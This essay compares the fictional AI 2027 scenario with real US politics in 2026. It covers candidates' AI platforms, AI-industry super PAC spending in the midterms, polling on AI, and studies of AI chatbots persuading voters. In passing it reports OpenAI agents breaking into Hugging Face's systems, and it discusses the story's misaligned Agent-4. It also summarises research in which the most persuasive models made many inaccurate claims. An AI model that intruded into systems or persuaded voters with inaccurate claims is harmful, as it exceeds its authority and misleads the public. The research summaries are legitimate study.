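The midterms were an early test of whether an approaching election would make Trump support a slowdown, and the result was discouraging. He ruled one out after his September summit with Xi, less than six weeks before the election. Perhaps he thought that few people would vote on AI, or that those who did would prefer to stay ahead of China.

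Officials also have less reason to fear voters if they expect powerful AI soon. A president who expects superintelligence in 2035 faces ordinary political pressure, because voters will judge the results of his policy several times before then. One who expects it in 2027 may think that success would make his party unbeatable, or that the election will no longer matter much. Fear of defeat could also speed up development. A company that expected a stricter president might try to finish its most sensitive work before 20 January 2029, and an outgoing administration might help it.

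Officials can only expect punishment for things voters notice. People notice when they lose their jobs or when an AI breaks into a company's computers, so politicians have reason to respond to both at any point in the cycle. A company handing its research over to AI is much harder for the public to notice. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already passed the point its own safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". If she is right, the company passed it before the midterms, and most voters did not know the threshold existed.

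## Whether candidates offer voters a real choice on AI

Voters can influence a decision still open in November 2028 only if the candidates would decide it differently. The candidates in AI 2027 sound so alike that voters could hardly tell whether they would. By late 2026 the likely real contenders differed more, most of all on the development of advanced AI itself. But few had backed their positions by introducing or signing legislation, and most Americans saw little difference between the parties.

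### The platforms in AI 2027

In the fictional campaign of AI 2027, all the candidates promise to provide a safety net for people who lose their jobs, be tough on OpenBrain's leaders, make AI safe and beat China. Their one clear disagreement is over whether Congress should control the AI.

The economist Anthony Downs gave the classic explanation for this kind of convergence in 1957. If two candidates mainly want to win, each gains votes by moving toward the voter in the middle, until their positions are nearly the same. In the story, most people want AI to stop and fear job losses, and hardly anyone wants China to win. A candidate who ignored any of these concerns would lose votes.

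Identical promises aren't always bad for voters. Both candidates may promise what most people want because they anticipate how voters will react. If both would keep their word, most people get the policy they want whoever wins.

The promises in the candidates' platforms in AI 2027 can conflict, as they do in the committee's vote on Agent-4. A candidate who promises both safety and victory hasn't said which they would sacrifice. Two candidates with the same platform could therefore make opposite decisions in office, and voters would find out only afterwards.

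In 1963 the political scientist Donald Stokes introduced the term *valence issue* for a subject on which everyone wants the same result. On such issues, voters compare how likely each candidate is to deliver that result. The Vice President in AI 2027 campaigns this way when he points to the administration's record. Voters can make the comparison tolerably well for inflation, because they see prices in the shops, but they have little basis for it when only OpenBrain can examine the AI.

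A better way to compare candidates is by what each would give up. Signatures, votes and bills are the best evidence of what a candidate would do, because politicians usually lose some support over them. Speeches are weaker evidence, though they show what the candidate thinks voters want.

### The contenders in late 2026

| Likely contender | Signed, voted for or formally proposed | Said |
|---|---|---|
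| Vice President JD Vance (Republican) | No AI law of his own. He serves in an administration that opposes strict rules | Predictions of catastrophe could be a "Trojan horse" for harmful regulation |
| Senator Ted Cruz of Texas (Republican) | Sought a federal ban on state AI rules, then voted to drop it in 2025 | AI needs "substantially more regulation" |
| Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida (Republican) | Signed limits on data center construction and proposed an AI bill of rights | Opposing AI restrictions is a "losing position" |
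| Governor Gavin Newsom of California (Democrat) | Vetoed one frontier AI bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in 2025 | Washington should adopt California's rules or treat them as a minimum |
| Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois (Democrat) | Signed a 2025 ban on AI therapy | AI threatens humanity, and Washington should act immediately |
| Representative Ro Khanna of California (Democrat) | Co-sponsors a bill to ban superintelligence | Releasing an uncertified model should be a crime |
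| Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut (Democrat) | Co-sponsors a bill to keep AI companions away from minors | Regulation should let research continue safely |
| Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona (Democrat) | Published a plan with a trust fund for workers | Congress should legislate on AI |

Many of the statements in the last column date from September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May, resigned and accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. Within 24 hours at least 22 elected leaders, including Pritzker, Kelly, Murphy and Khanna, responded by calling for legislation. Most were Democrats. Politicians who respond that quickly are clearly watching public opinion, but they can also quickly drop a position they adopted in a day.

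### Who would restrict advanced AI

A contest between Khanna and Vance, who stand furthest apart, would give voters a real choice about whether anyone may build superintelligence. Khanna co-sponsored the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September. The bill would forbid anyone to develop superintelligence, and would pause work on advanced AI until a new federal regulator had rules in place. President Trump calls warnings of human extinction a hoax, and Vance wants the government to encourage the technology, according to The American Conservative's *Potential Vance Challengers Adopt AI Criticism Ahead Of ’28*.

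Khanna's own proposals are milder than the Sanders bill. He wants a federal agency like the ones for nuclear power and aviation, with criminal penalties for companies that release models without certification. A rule about releases would have done little in AI 2027, where OpenBrain uses the dangerous system internally and never sells it. The Sanders bill covers development, so it would apply before a company released anything. In a campaign, both proposals would probably be called strict regulation.

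Most of the other Democrats fall between Khanna and Vance. Murphy says regulation can easily solve the problem of the race between companies without stopping research. Pritzker demands action without specifying a rule. Pete Buttigieg, the former transportation secretary, has called for a "kill switch" for rogue AI, and Newsom signed an order on 18 September to explore requiring one for the most advanced models.

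Newsom's record makes his position harder to read. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that included requirements for catastrophic risk assessments and shutdown capabilities (Jolyen, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*). He argued that the bill singled out large models whether or not they were used for anything risky. The next year he signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. He is now exploring a requirement much like one he vetoed two years earlier. He may have changed his mind as AI improved, or he may be responding to a shift in public opinion. The second explanation would still be good news for voters, though he might drop the position after the election.

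A kill switch also doesn't settle the hardest question, which is when to use it. In AI 2027, OpenBrain can turn Agent-4 off at any time, and the dispute is over whether to do it. A candidate who promises a kill switch should say who would control it and what evidence would justify using it.

Among Republicans, Cruz has changed his public statements the most. He told CNN that the recent warnings were "scary as hell" and that Congress had to act. Earlier he had led the effort to bar states from regulating AI for up to ten years. When that effort collapsed in July 2025, he joined a 99–1 Senate vote to remove the ban from a budget bill. Murphy and Kelly voted the same way, so the vote doesn't distinguish the three.

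Cruz's old and new positions may be compatible. A national law could be strict, or it could be weak and mainly cancel stricter laws in California and New York. Voters can learn little from his support for "more regulation" until he says which he wants.

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, another possible Republican candidate, has made a more definite proposal. His 2025 bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would require developers to put advanced AI through a federal evaluation program before deploying it. Hawley is closer to many Democrats on this than he is to Vance. If Hawley and Vance competed for the nomination, Republican primary voters could have a clearer choice about advanced AI than voters in November. This supports the argument that the primaries matter more than the general election, though only if the challengers stay in the race long enough for their differences with Vance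 to matter.

### Data centers, jobs and children

Other AI policies get more attention in campaigns. Some would barely affect AGI development, and others might affect it without voters intending it.

DeSantis has done more than any other contender to restrict data centers, the buildings full of chips that train and run AI. He argues that they raise electricity bills and strain the grid, and in the spring of 2026 he signed a law limiting their construction in Florida. Such a state law mostly moves construction to another state. Hawley would go further with a bill he and Blumenthal proposed in February, which according to The American Conservative would effectively stop new data centers anywhere in the country from relying on existing power grids. If companies couldn't build their own power plants fast enough, such a law could slow the training of new models considerably. But the reason for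 the law would be voters' dislike of their electricity bills, and a future Congress could repeal it once electricity became cheap.

The candidates are closest together on sharing the wealth from AI. Gardels, in *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, describes how politicians in both parties and AI companies came to favor some kind of public stake in the industry. Newsom wants "universal basic capital", in which families own shares in the AI economy. Cruz likes the idea of a public wealth fund as long as people hold index or mutual funds and the government doesn't own AI companies directly. Trump has called the idea of public ownership very interesting. Kelly's trust fund would, among other things, pay to train workers whose jobs AI threatens.

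Proposals to share AI profits with the public are the part of real politics that most resembles AI 2027, where both parties promise a basic income, but they differ in how much control they would give the government over AGI. Sanders, whom few people expect to run again, wants a one-time tax that would take half of the AI companies' stock. The government would get voting shares and equal representation on each company's board, so it could block decisions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed a 2.5% tax that large companies would pay in shares. That could eventually be worth a great deal to the public, but such a small stake would give the government little power to stop a training run. Newsom's family accounts and Cruz's index funds wouldn't give it that power either. Any of these plans could satisfy voters who want a share of the profits, but only Sanders's would also give the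 public control over the technology.

Child safety divides the parties even less. DeSantis's proposed bill of rights includes parental controls. Murphy and Hawley, who disagree on most other issues, both support a bill to keep AI companions away from minors, and Newsom signed a California law on companion chatbots in 2025. These measures could protect many children, but they restrict products, so a company could comply with all of them while automating its own research.

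### A candidate who would run on AI safety

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, is likely to run for president on AI safety, according to two people who know his plans. One of them called his chances a "keyhole shot", and Carson had not made a final decision when McHugh reported this for Politico after the midterms in *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president*. Carson left Congress in 2005 and last worked in government in 2016.

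Carson co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, and Public First Action, a group with a network of super PACs. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Many of the people encouraging him are effective altruists, members of a movement that uses research to work out how to do the most good. Some of them think there is a chance that AI will kill or enslave people before November 2028 and the election will never take place.

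He could affect the choice voters have without coming close to the nomination. In a televised debate he could ask Newsom or Murphy whether they would stop a training run if China were two months behind, and voters would at least see if they evaded the question. Candidates who run on one issue sometimes push better-placed rivals to adopt their position, but they can also fail so badly that everyone else concludes the issue wins no votes.

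Carson's money could also be a liability. Public First Action has received $40 million from Anthropic and $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Politico's polling found that Americans don't notably distinguish Anthropic from other AI companies, although people in the industry think its support for regulation sets it apart. An opponent could call Carson an AI company's candidate, and many voters would probably believe it. Carson would also have to explain to Democratic primary voters why his network spent millions on Republicans in 2026.

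### Advice from OpenAI

OpenAI wants to influence the candidates' platforms before they are settled. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, who was once Al Gore's press secretary, sent a private memo to about six potential candidates and several members of Congress. Politico obtained the memo, and the Romanian site DCNews published a summary. Lehane advises the candidates to offer a middle way between letting AI develop without limits and leaving it under the control of a self-appointed elite. He also tells them to assure voters that humans will keep making the important decisions.

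He also warns Democrats that if opposition to data centers makes the United States lose its lead over China, having supported that opposition could be a liability in 2028, as the 2002 vote for the Iraq war was for later candidates. Hillary Clinton's vote hurt her badly in the 2008 primaries. The comparison holds only if voters see the damage by 2028 and blame the opponents of data centers for it, and neither seems likely within two years.

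A public version, "2028: The AI Election", appeared on 4 November, the day after the midterms. According to Jolyen, it calls for enforceable safety standards, independent assessments and ways to restrict or shut down dangerous systems. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which contained some of the same ideas. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, noticed the change of tone. Key4biz's *Vittoria dei Democratici e rivolta contro i data center* (2026) reports her objection that the agenda does not require companies to share their gains with workers or pay for the jobs they eliminate.

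Lehane had given similar advice in January, before the midterms, when he suggested free access to basic AI tools, a national tracker of productivity gains and age checks for children (Jones, 2026, *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections*). Shutdown mechanisms and outside assessment are much more demanding, so OpenAI now concedes more to the public's fears than it did ten months earlier.

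If most candidates took Lehane's advice, their platforms would resemble those in AI 2027. They would all promise human control, help for workers and a lead over China, and none would say what to do when these aims conflict. That would suit a company that wants to keep building AI. But many candidates might run on similar platforms anyway, because few voters object to any of these promises, so convergence in 2028 wouldn't prove that OpenAI's advice worked.

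### Money from both sides

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, puts more direct pressure on candidates. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It wants a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. It had raised $140 million by the summer of 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Big AI is Blitzing Washington*, an opinion piece hostile to the group.

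OpenAI says it neither funds nor directs Leading the Future. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* found that Lehane had advised on setting it up, and that the head of an affiliated group had said in a text message that OpenAI was one of four organizations funding his work. A spokesman for Leading the Future denied that OpenAI had ever given it money. Whatever OpenAI's formal role, a candidate who reads Lehane's memo knows that the company's president has paid for campaigns against politicians who wanted stricter rules.

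The group spent $27.38 million on the 2026 primaries. According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report, the group considers primaries the better investment because new candidates are less well known and have fewer fixed opinions about AI. It spent about $8 million of this total opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's main AI safety law. Bores lost his congressional primary in June.

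One defeat like that can influence politicians who never face the group. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, told Wired that the group wanted to intimidate lawmakers into staying away from AI safety altogether. If she is right, the group succeeds when lawmakers decide not to make proposals, and a count of winners and losers would miss that. The reaction to Coxon's resignation suggests that any such fear had limits, since 22 politicians took the other side within a day, less than three months after Bores lost.

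Groups that want stricter rules have less money, but still a lot. They include Public First Action, backed by $40 million from Anthropic, and Guardrails Alliance, which spent heavily against candidates it considered too close to the industry. Leading the Future says it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign, and Guardrails Alliance has promised to oppose the candidates the industry backs. Having organized, funded groups on both sides gives candidates some reason to choose between them. But the groups mainly disagree about whether Congress should override the states. That question matters, but it concerns who writes the rules, and a national law could be strict or lax.

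### What the midterms can tell us

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. They were on course for 258 seats in the House and at least 54 in the Senate, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* (2026). Groups that spent money on AI policy had a direct stake in several races.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
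| South Carolina, Senate | Two committees spent $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st House district | Leading the Future spent over $500,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican), and Guardrails Alliance opposed him | Flint lost |
| North Carolina, 1st House district | Leading the Future spent over $500,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Buckhout lost |
| Florida, House | Leading the Future backed Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Moskowitz kept his seat |
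| California, House | Guardrails Alliance spent heavily against Jimmy Gomez (Democrat) and gave $300,000 in support to Angela Gonzalez-Torres | Gonzalez-Torres won |

The candidates' party explains the results about as well as a revolt against the AI industry does. The results look most like a revolt in South Carolina, which hadn't sent a Democrat to the Senate for more than two decades. But the Republicans backed by Leading the Future lost, while the Democrat it backed in Florida won. Public First, which is on the other side of the AI policy debate, also did better with Democrats, and several Republicans it supported lost. If voters had been choosing by AI policy, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's, and there is no sign that they did.

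Other big spenders also did badly that year. The Senate Leadership Fund, the main Republican super PAC for Senate races, spent more than $558 million and lost its five biggest contests, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. The crypto industry spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate and failed. The president's party usually loses midterms, and this time voters were also angry about living costs and the war in Iran. Popular Information's *Pretend I'm on the ballot* (2026) points to another explanation, which is that the winning Democrats in Georgia, Texas and Michigan had all made Trump's alleged corruption a central issue.

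Leading the Future's many victories are no better as evidence. It gave most of its money to candidates who were already expected to win, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Its record in primaries is more impressive. With its help, Buckhout won a crowded North Carolina primary in the spring, but lost in November. That fits the group's theory that money matters most when voters know little about the candidates and can't choose by party. Voters in presidential primaries can't choose by party either, but the leading candidates are famous, so money should matter less.

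Both candidates in the table's California race, Gomez and Gonzalez-Torres, were Democrats. They could face each other in November because California puts the top two primary candidates on the ballot whatever their party. The national swing to the Democrats therefore can't explain why Gomez lost, but that doesn't mean AI does. Gonzalez-Torres was a challenger from the left in a year when voters wanted change, and she disagreed with Gomez about much more than technology.

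In Ohio, Brown promised to take on the "crypto/data center crowd" and won by about four points, two years after losing by about four. But he had softened on crypto during the campaign, and most Democrats did better than in 2024. His promise shows that an experienced politician thought opposing data centers would help him, but not how many votes it won him.

One exit poll seems to suggest the opposite. The Daily Caller News Foundation, which doesn't name the pollster, reports that 56% of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. The figure is easy to misread because voters in such polls can call any number of issues a major factor. This question also combined AI with data centers, so voters worried about electricity bills would give the same answer as those worried about extinction. According to Playtech's *OpenAI ar vrea să influențeze politicile pentru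 alegerile prezidențiale*, a Romanian article that draws on TechCrunch, AI was not one of the dominant themes of the election, although opposition to data centers became important in several races.

The midterms therefore give good evidence that AI changed what candidates said, but much weaker evidence that it changed who won. The new Senate majority could reveal more about where the contenders stand than the campaign did. Democratic leaders will control the Senate's agenda from January 2027, and Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the committee that handles most AI legislation. With 54 seats, Democrats can't overcome a filibuster on their own, and Trump can veto anything they pass, but they can hold votes. A vote on the Sanders bill would force Murphy and Kelly to vote for or against a ban on superintelligence, which neither has had to do.

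### How much voters care

In AI 2027, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem in October 2027. The real figure was 1% in September 2026, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, which counts AI under "advancement of computers/technology". A 20% share would have put AI second, behind the government and poor leadership (30%) and ahead of inflation (13%), the economy in general (11%) and immigration (10%).

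The share of people who named technology had hardly changed by then in response to real events. It was below 0.5% in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and 1% in August. The September survey was dated the 1st, a week before Coxon resigned, so it probably missed much of the effect of that month's warnings.

A rise of 19 points in thirteen months would be unusual but has precedents. In January 2008, 38% of Americans named an economic issue as the most important problem. By February 2009, after the banking crisis, 86% did. The leak in AI 2027 is meant to be that kind of shock. But people were losing homes and jobs in 2008. A leaked memo about a misaligned AI is only a warning, and so far warnings have changed this number very little.

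Gallup's question also understates how much people care about an issue, because most people name only one or two problems. In September 2026, 7% named war in the Middle East. A month later, 47% of registered voters said the war in Iran was extremely important to their vote, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. So some of the 99% of Americans who didn't name technology may still care about AI.

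Surveys that ask about AI directly find strong opinions. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. This suggests that a real candidate who had to choose between safety and beating China would lose fewer votes by choosing safety.

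Opinion on data centers is even firmer. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) found that seven in ten Americans oppose having one nearby, and 48% strongly oppose it. This is probably why politicians have signed laws about data centers but have mostly just given speeches about superintelligence.

AI usually ranks below the cost of living in polls of voters' concerns. Just before the midterms, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that an AP-NORC survey had put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. AI did best in Emerson College's September poll, where AI regulation ranked behind the war with Iran and just after immigration and gasoline prices, according to UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*. That is a high position for an issue that hardly existed in 2024.

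### Will 2028 be the AI election?

Lehane, Gardels and Carson's supporters all expect AI to dominate the next presidential race. One person who knows Carson's plans is 90% confident that AI will be deeply salient. All of them have something to gain from these forecasts. Lehane works for the largest AI company, Gardels has long argued for universal basic capital, and Carson's supporters need AI to dominate because he has little else to run on. They may still be right, and Plan A describes much the same campaign.

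The best argument for the claim is that AI has two more years to affect people's lives. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* calculates that, at the recent pace, the best models will be 250 times as capable by the election, and expects the disruption to be deeply personal for voters. The arithmetic is right, since eight doublings make 256, but it doesn't mean AI will take 250 times as many jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers who worry technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%. At that rate it would reach about 41% by the autumn of 2028. In September 2026, though, only 1% of Americans named unemployment as the top problem, so the fear had not yet become a general alarm about jobs.

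If AI puts many people out of work, much of the anger may appear in polls as concern about the economy. According to Lehane's memo, data centers have already become a symbol of the cost of living. Voters who have lost income usually punish the party in power, whether or not they prefer a particular AI policy. In that case, AI could decide who becomes president without the campaign settling anything about superintelligence.

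Voters would also need to connect the issue to a party, which they don't yet do. Two-thirds of adults disapprove of how Trump handles AI, but few think either party would handle it better. Voters may not have had time to notice how the parties differ, since the AP-NORC poll came out a month after Coxon's resignation, and campaigns partly serve to teach them. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans say AI is moving too fast. The next Democratic nominee therefore has a reason to run against Vance's optimism, and Cruz, DeSantis and Hawley have an audience in the Republican primaries.

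Vance was the clear favorite for the Republican nomination in late 2026, and many considered Newsom the Democratic favorite. A race between them would offer voters a real choice about whether Washington should impose safety rules on AI companies, but much less of one about stopping AI development. Newsom has signed transparency rules and is considering a kill switch, but he has never said he would halt a leading American project while a Chinese one was close behind, and no vote or veto of his indicates whether he would.

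## How AI is used to win votes

In AI 2027, the Oversight Committee controls the best tool for persuading voters, an AI called Safer-3. Tests in February 2028 of the story show that Safer-3, given a government's resources, could run mass influence campaigns better than the CIA, at lower cost and with less risk of being traced. By March, it could be the best campaign adviser in the world. Since AI 2027 was published, researchers have measured how well real AI models change political opinions, and campaigns have reportedly begun using such models on voters.

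### The equal access rule

The committee's members support different candidates, but an earlier agreement lets them read one another's AI logs. Nobody can get campaign advice in secret, so they have to decide together what help to allow. Some members argue that the sitting government should be free to ask which policies people want, because the public also benefits if the government adopts them. Others reply that the same argument applies to the government's opponents. The committee chooses the *equal access rule*, which gives both major parties the same amount of help.

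The AI Futures Project attributes this decision partly to idealism and partly to the threat of whistleblowing. If the public learned that the committee was picking the next president, Congress and the courts would react badly too. The rule is thus an example of an anticipated reaction, and the committee has reason to fear exposure, since a leak turned the country against OpenBrain only five months earlier. But the rule protects voters only while outsiders can still respond to a scandal. No law requires equal access, and the public can't read the logs. By September the committee includes the President and several of his allies but few supporters of the candidate running against his party, and the rule survives because enough members keep voting for it.

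If the AI improves both candidates' speeches equally, neither gains much on the other, and voters hear two better-argued cases. Policy advice helps the two campaigns less equally. Suppose Safer-3 tells both in April that voters are afraid of war with China. The President can sign a treaty, which the challenger can only promise. The AI Futures Project partly answers this by saying that the challenger can get the same advice and try to stop the President taking the credit. That could work for an idea the challenger announces first, but it works less well when people are already experiencing the peace, and the Vice President's rise in the polls comes mostly from things the administration did.

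Smaller parties get no help under the rule, though they can affect close elections. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, while Ralph Nader of the Green Party received more than 97,000 there. In AI 2027, a third candidate who promised to stop AI could clearly appeal to voters, because neither major party promises this, but would face two opponents with superhuman advisers. The committee also makes the rule during the primaries, and AI 2027 doesn't explain whether a party's share of the help goes to all its contenders or to a party organization that might favor one of them.

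### Conversations with voters

The best evidence on real candidates comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the AI to stay polite and factual and to fit its arguments to each person's stated preferences. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in a Nature commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that a conversation moved support by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. They estimate that ordinary political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. The effect of the AI conversations was larger among people who opposed the AI's candidate. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris after about six minutes of conversation, according to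 Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*.

Lin and colleagues also asked participants how they would vote if the election were that day, since people can warm to a candidate and still vote for the other one. Talking with the pro-Harris AI raised the share choosing Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and talking with the pro-Trump AI raised the share choosing Trump by 1.4. Each AI also made its own candidate's supporters more likely to vote, without noticeably discouraging the other candidate's supporters.

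The same team found larger effects outside the US presidential race. In that race, people who had talked to the pro-Harris AI were 3.1 points more likely to choose Harris than people who had talked to the pro-Trump one. The equivalent figure was 8.4 points for Mark Carney in Canada's 2025 election and 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski in Poland's. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the shift in support reached double digits. Americans had firm opinions of Trump by 2024, and probably much vaguer ones about psychedelics. If that explains the difference, AI could have more effect in 2028, when neither nominee will have run as a sitting president before, and still more when it promotes a little-known primary candidate.

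*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) tested what makes an AI persuasive by having nearly 77,000 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 3.6 points more. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which worked better than storytelling or appeals to the listener's moral values. Combining the best model, training and instructions gave an estimated shift of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed.

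These persuasive facts were often wrong. Overall, the fact-checks rated 81% of the AI's claims as accurate, but in the most persuasive combination 30% were inaccurate. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to concentrate on information. But lying doesn't seem to be what made the AI persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Packing a conversation with claims seems to both persuade people and produce more errors.

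The accuracy results also cast doubt on the equal access rule, because two parties can use the same AI and get help of different quality. In all three countries, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for left-leaning ones. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven leading models on two issues and found them substantially more persuasive when they argued for the Democratic position. On both issues that meant arguing for a policy, which may be easier than arguing against one. In Canada, the AI that supported Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative, did at least as well as the one that supported Carney. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that today's models favor one party's candidates, but a committee that wanted a fair election would have to measure the results as well as the hours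 of access.

### Better than the experts

Safer-3 is supposed to be better than any human campaigner. Real AI has already beaten expert human persuaders in one setting, text conversations between strangers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In three of them, an AI or a human tried to change someone's mind about a British policy question, and nobody told the listener which. The best human persuaders could win £1,000.

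| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
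| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |

No single human reliably beat the AI. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human. In the fourth experiment, listeners could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised about 15 pence more per person than canvassers whose firm had spent years collecting for that charity.

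The AI's advantage seems to be speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters. Campaign speeches and television advertisements have fixed lengths, so an AI that only drafts them would lose most of this advantage, while an AI that talks to voters itself would keep it. In AI 2027, however, the AI help that the two parties share is speeches and advice.

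This doesn't rule out a superhuman adviser. Safer-3 might choose better arguments, whereas today's models just offer more of them. Much of a campaign manager's skill also lies in deciding where to send the candidate and the money, which none of these experiments tested. But models' persuasiveness hasn't risen as much as their general ability. In the 2025 Science experiments, a tenfold increase in a model's computing power made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. Changes in how a company trained its model mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released less than a year apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

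### Why a campaign would gain less

The experimenters paid people to sit through a political argument, but a campaign first has to get voters to start one, and most people don't want to. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with standard campaign methods, taking into account both whether voters receive a message and whether they accept it. They concluded that chatbots probably weren't yet a substantial threat to democracy, because traditional methods were much easier to use on a large scale. They expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots.

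Participants in the American experiment also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia summary, 2025). That might have put them on guard, so a disguised attempt could work better. But they heard only one side, whereas a voter in Wisconsin in October hears from both campaigns, family and coworkers every day. If one side's AI tells her something, the other side's AI may contradict it that evening.

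The effects also fade. About a third of the shift remained a month later in the American experiment, and between 36 and 42% in the Science experiments. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A conversation during the March primaries would therefore have very little effect by November, and a campaign would do best to have its conversations late or to keep having them.

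Suppose only one candidate has the AI, and one voter in ten has a conversation with it as effective as the pro-Harris one. That would add roughly 0.2 points to the candidate's share of the vote (10% of 2.1), or about 0.07 points if the conversations take place a month before the election and their effects fade as the others did. Trump won Wisconsin, the closest state of 2024, by 0.9 points. If half of all voters had such a conversation in the last few days, the gain would be about one point, enough to matter there.

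The committee in AI 2027 assumes it could control who wins by having the AI help only one side. If the AI were only as persuasive as those researchers have measured, this would be true only in a very close race, or if the AI reached far more voters than campaigns usually get to talk to them. A much more persuasive AI would make this easier, but some psychologists think there are hard limits on how far anyone can change another person's opinions, and nobody has tested an AI like Safer-3.

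### How campaigns use AI now

Text messaging is the use of AI closest to the experiments. American campaigns send billions of texts each election cycle. Holding a real conversation by text used to require a volunteer, and AI removes that limit. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI this way. One is a July 2026 NPR story. According to its headline, AI could make political texts both more effective and more annoying. Another is a case study by a company called Convos of its work in a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. The case study is evidence that someone is trying to win votes this way, but because Convos is describing its own work, it is weak evidence that the work changed any votes.

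Writing messages is an older and simpler use of AI. The Democratic Party was testing AI drafts of fundraising appeals by 2023. Campaigns can also use AI to write a different message for every voter, which many people have feared since the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica claimed to do something similar in 2016. So far, tailoring seems to make messages little more persuasive. In the *Science* experiments, giving models people's opinions, age, party and other details made them only about 0.4 points more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. Campaigns may therefore gain less from detailed data on each voter than from sending everyone the same well-informed argument.

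A campaign can also ask a model to answer as a retired nurse in Ohio would, and test slogans on thousands of these *synthetic voters* overnight. The Science team tested a related idea by training a model on 56,283 real conversations to predict how far each reply would move a listener. Open models became 2.3 points more persuasive when this model picked the best of at least twelve replies. The leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps partly because their replies were similar to begin with. Predicting voters' reactions therefore helps, but far less than the committee expects when it imagines an AI that can tell a government what people want.

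These results partly ease the concern about unequal access. After this training, a model small enough to run on a laptop was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A minor party or a local campaign could afford such a model, and no committee could restrict access to it. The equal access rule matters in AI 2027 because Safer-3 is far more capable than any model outsiders can run.

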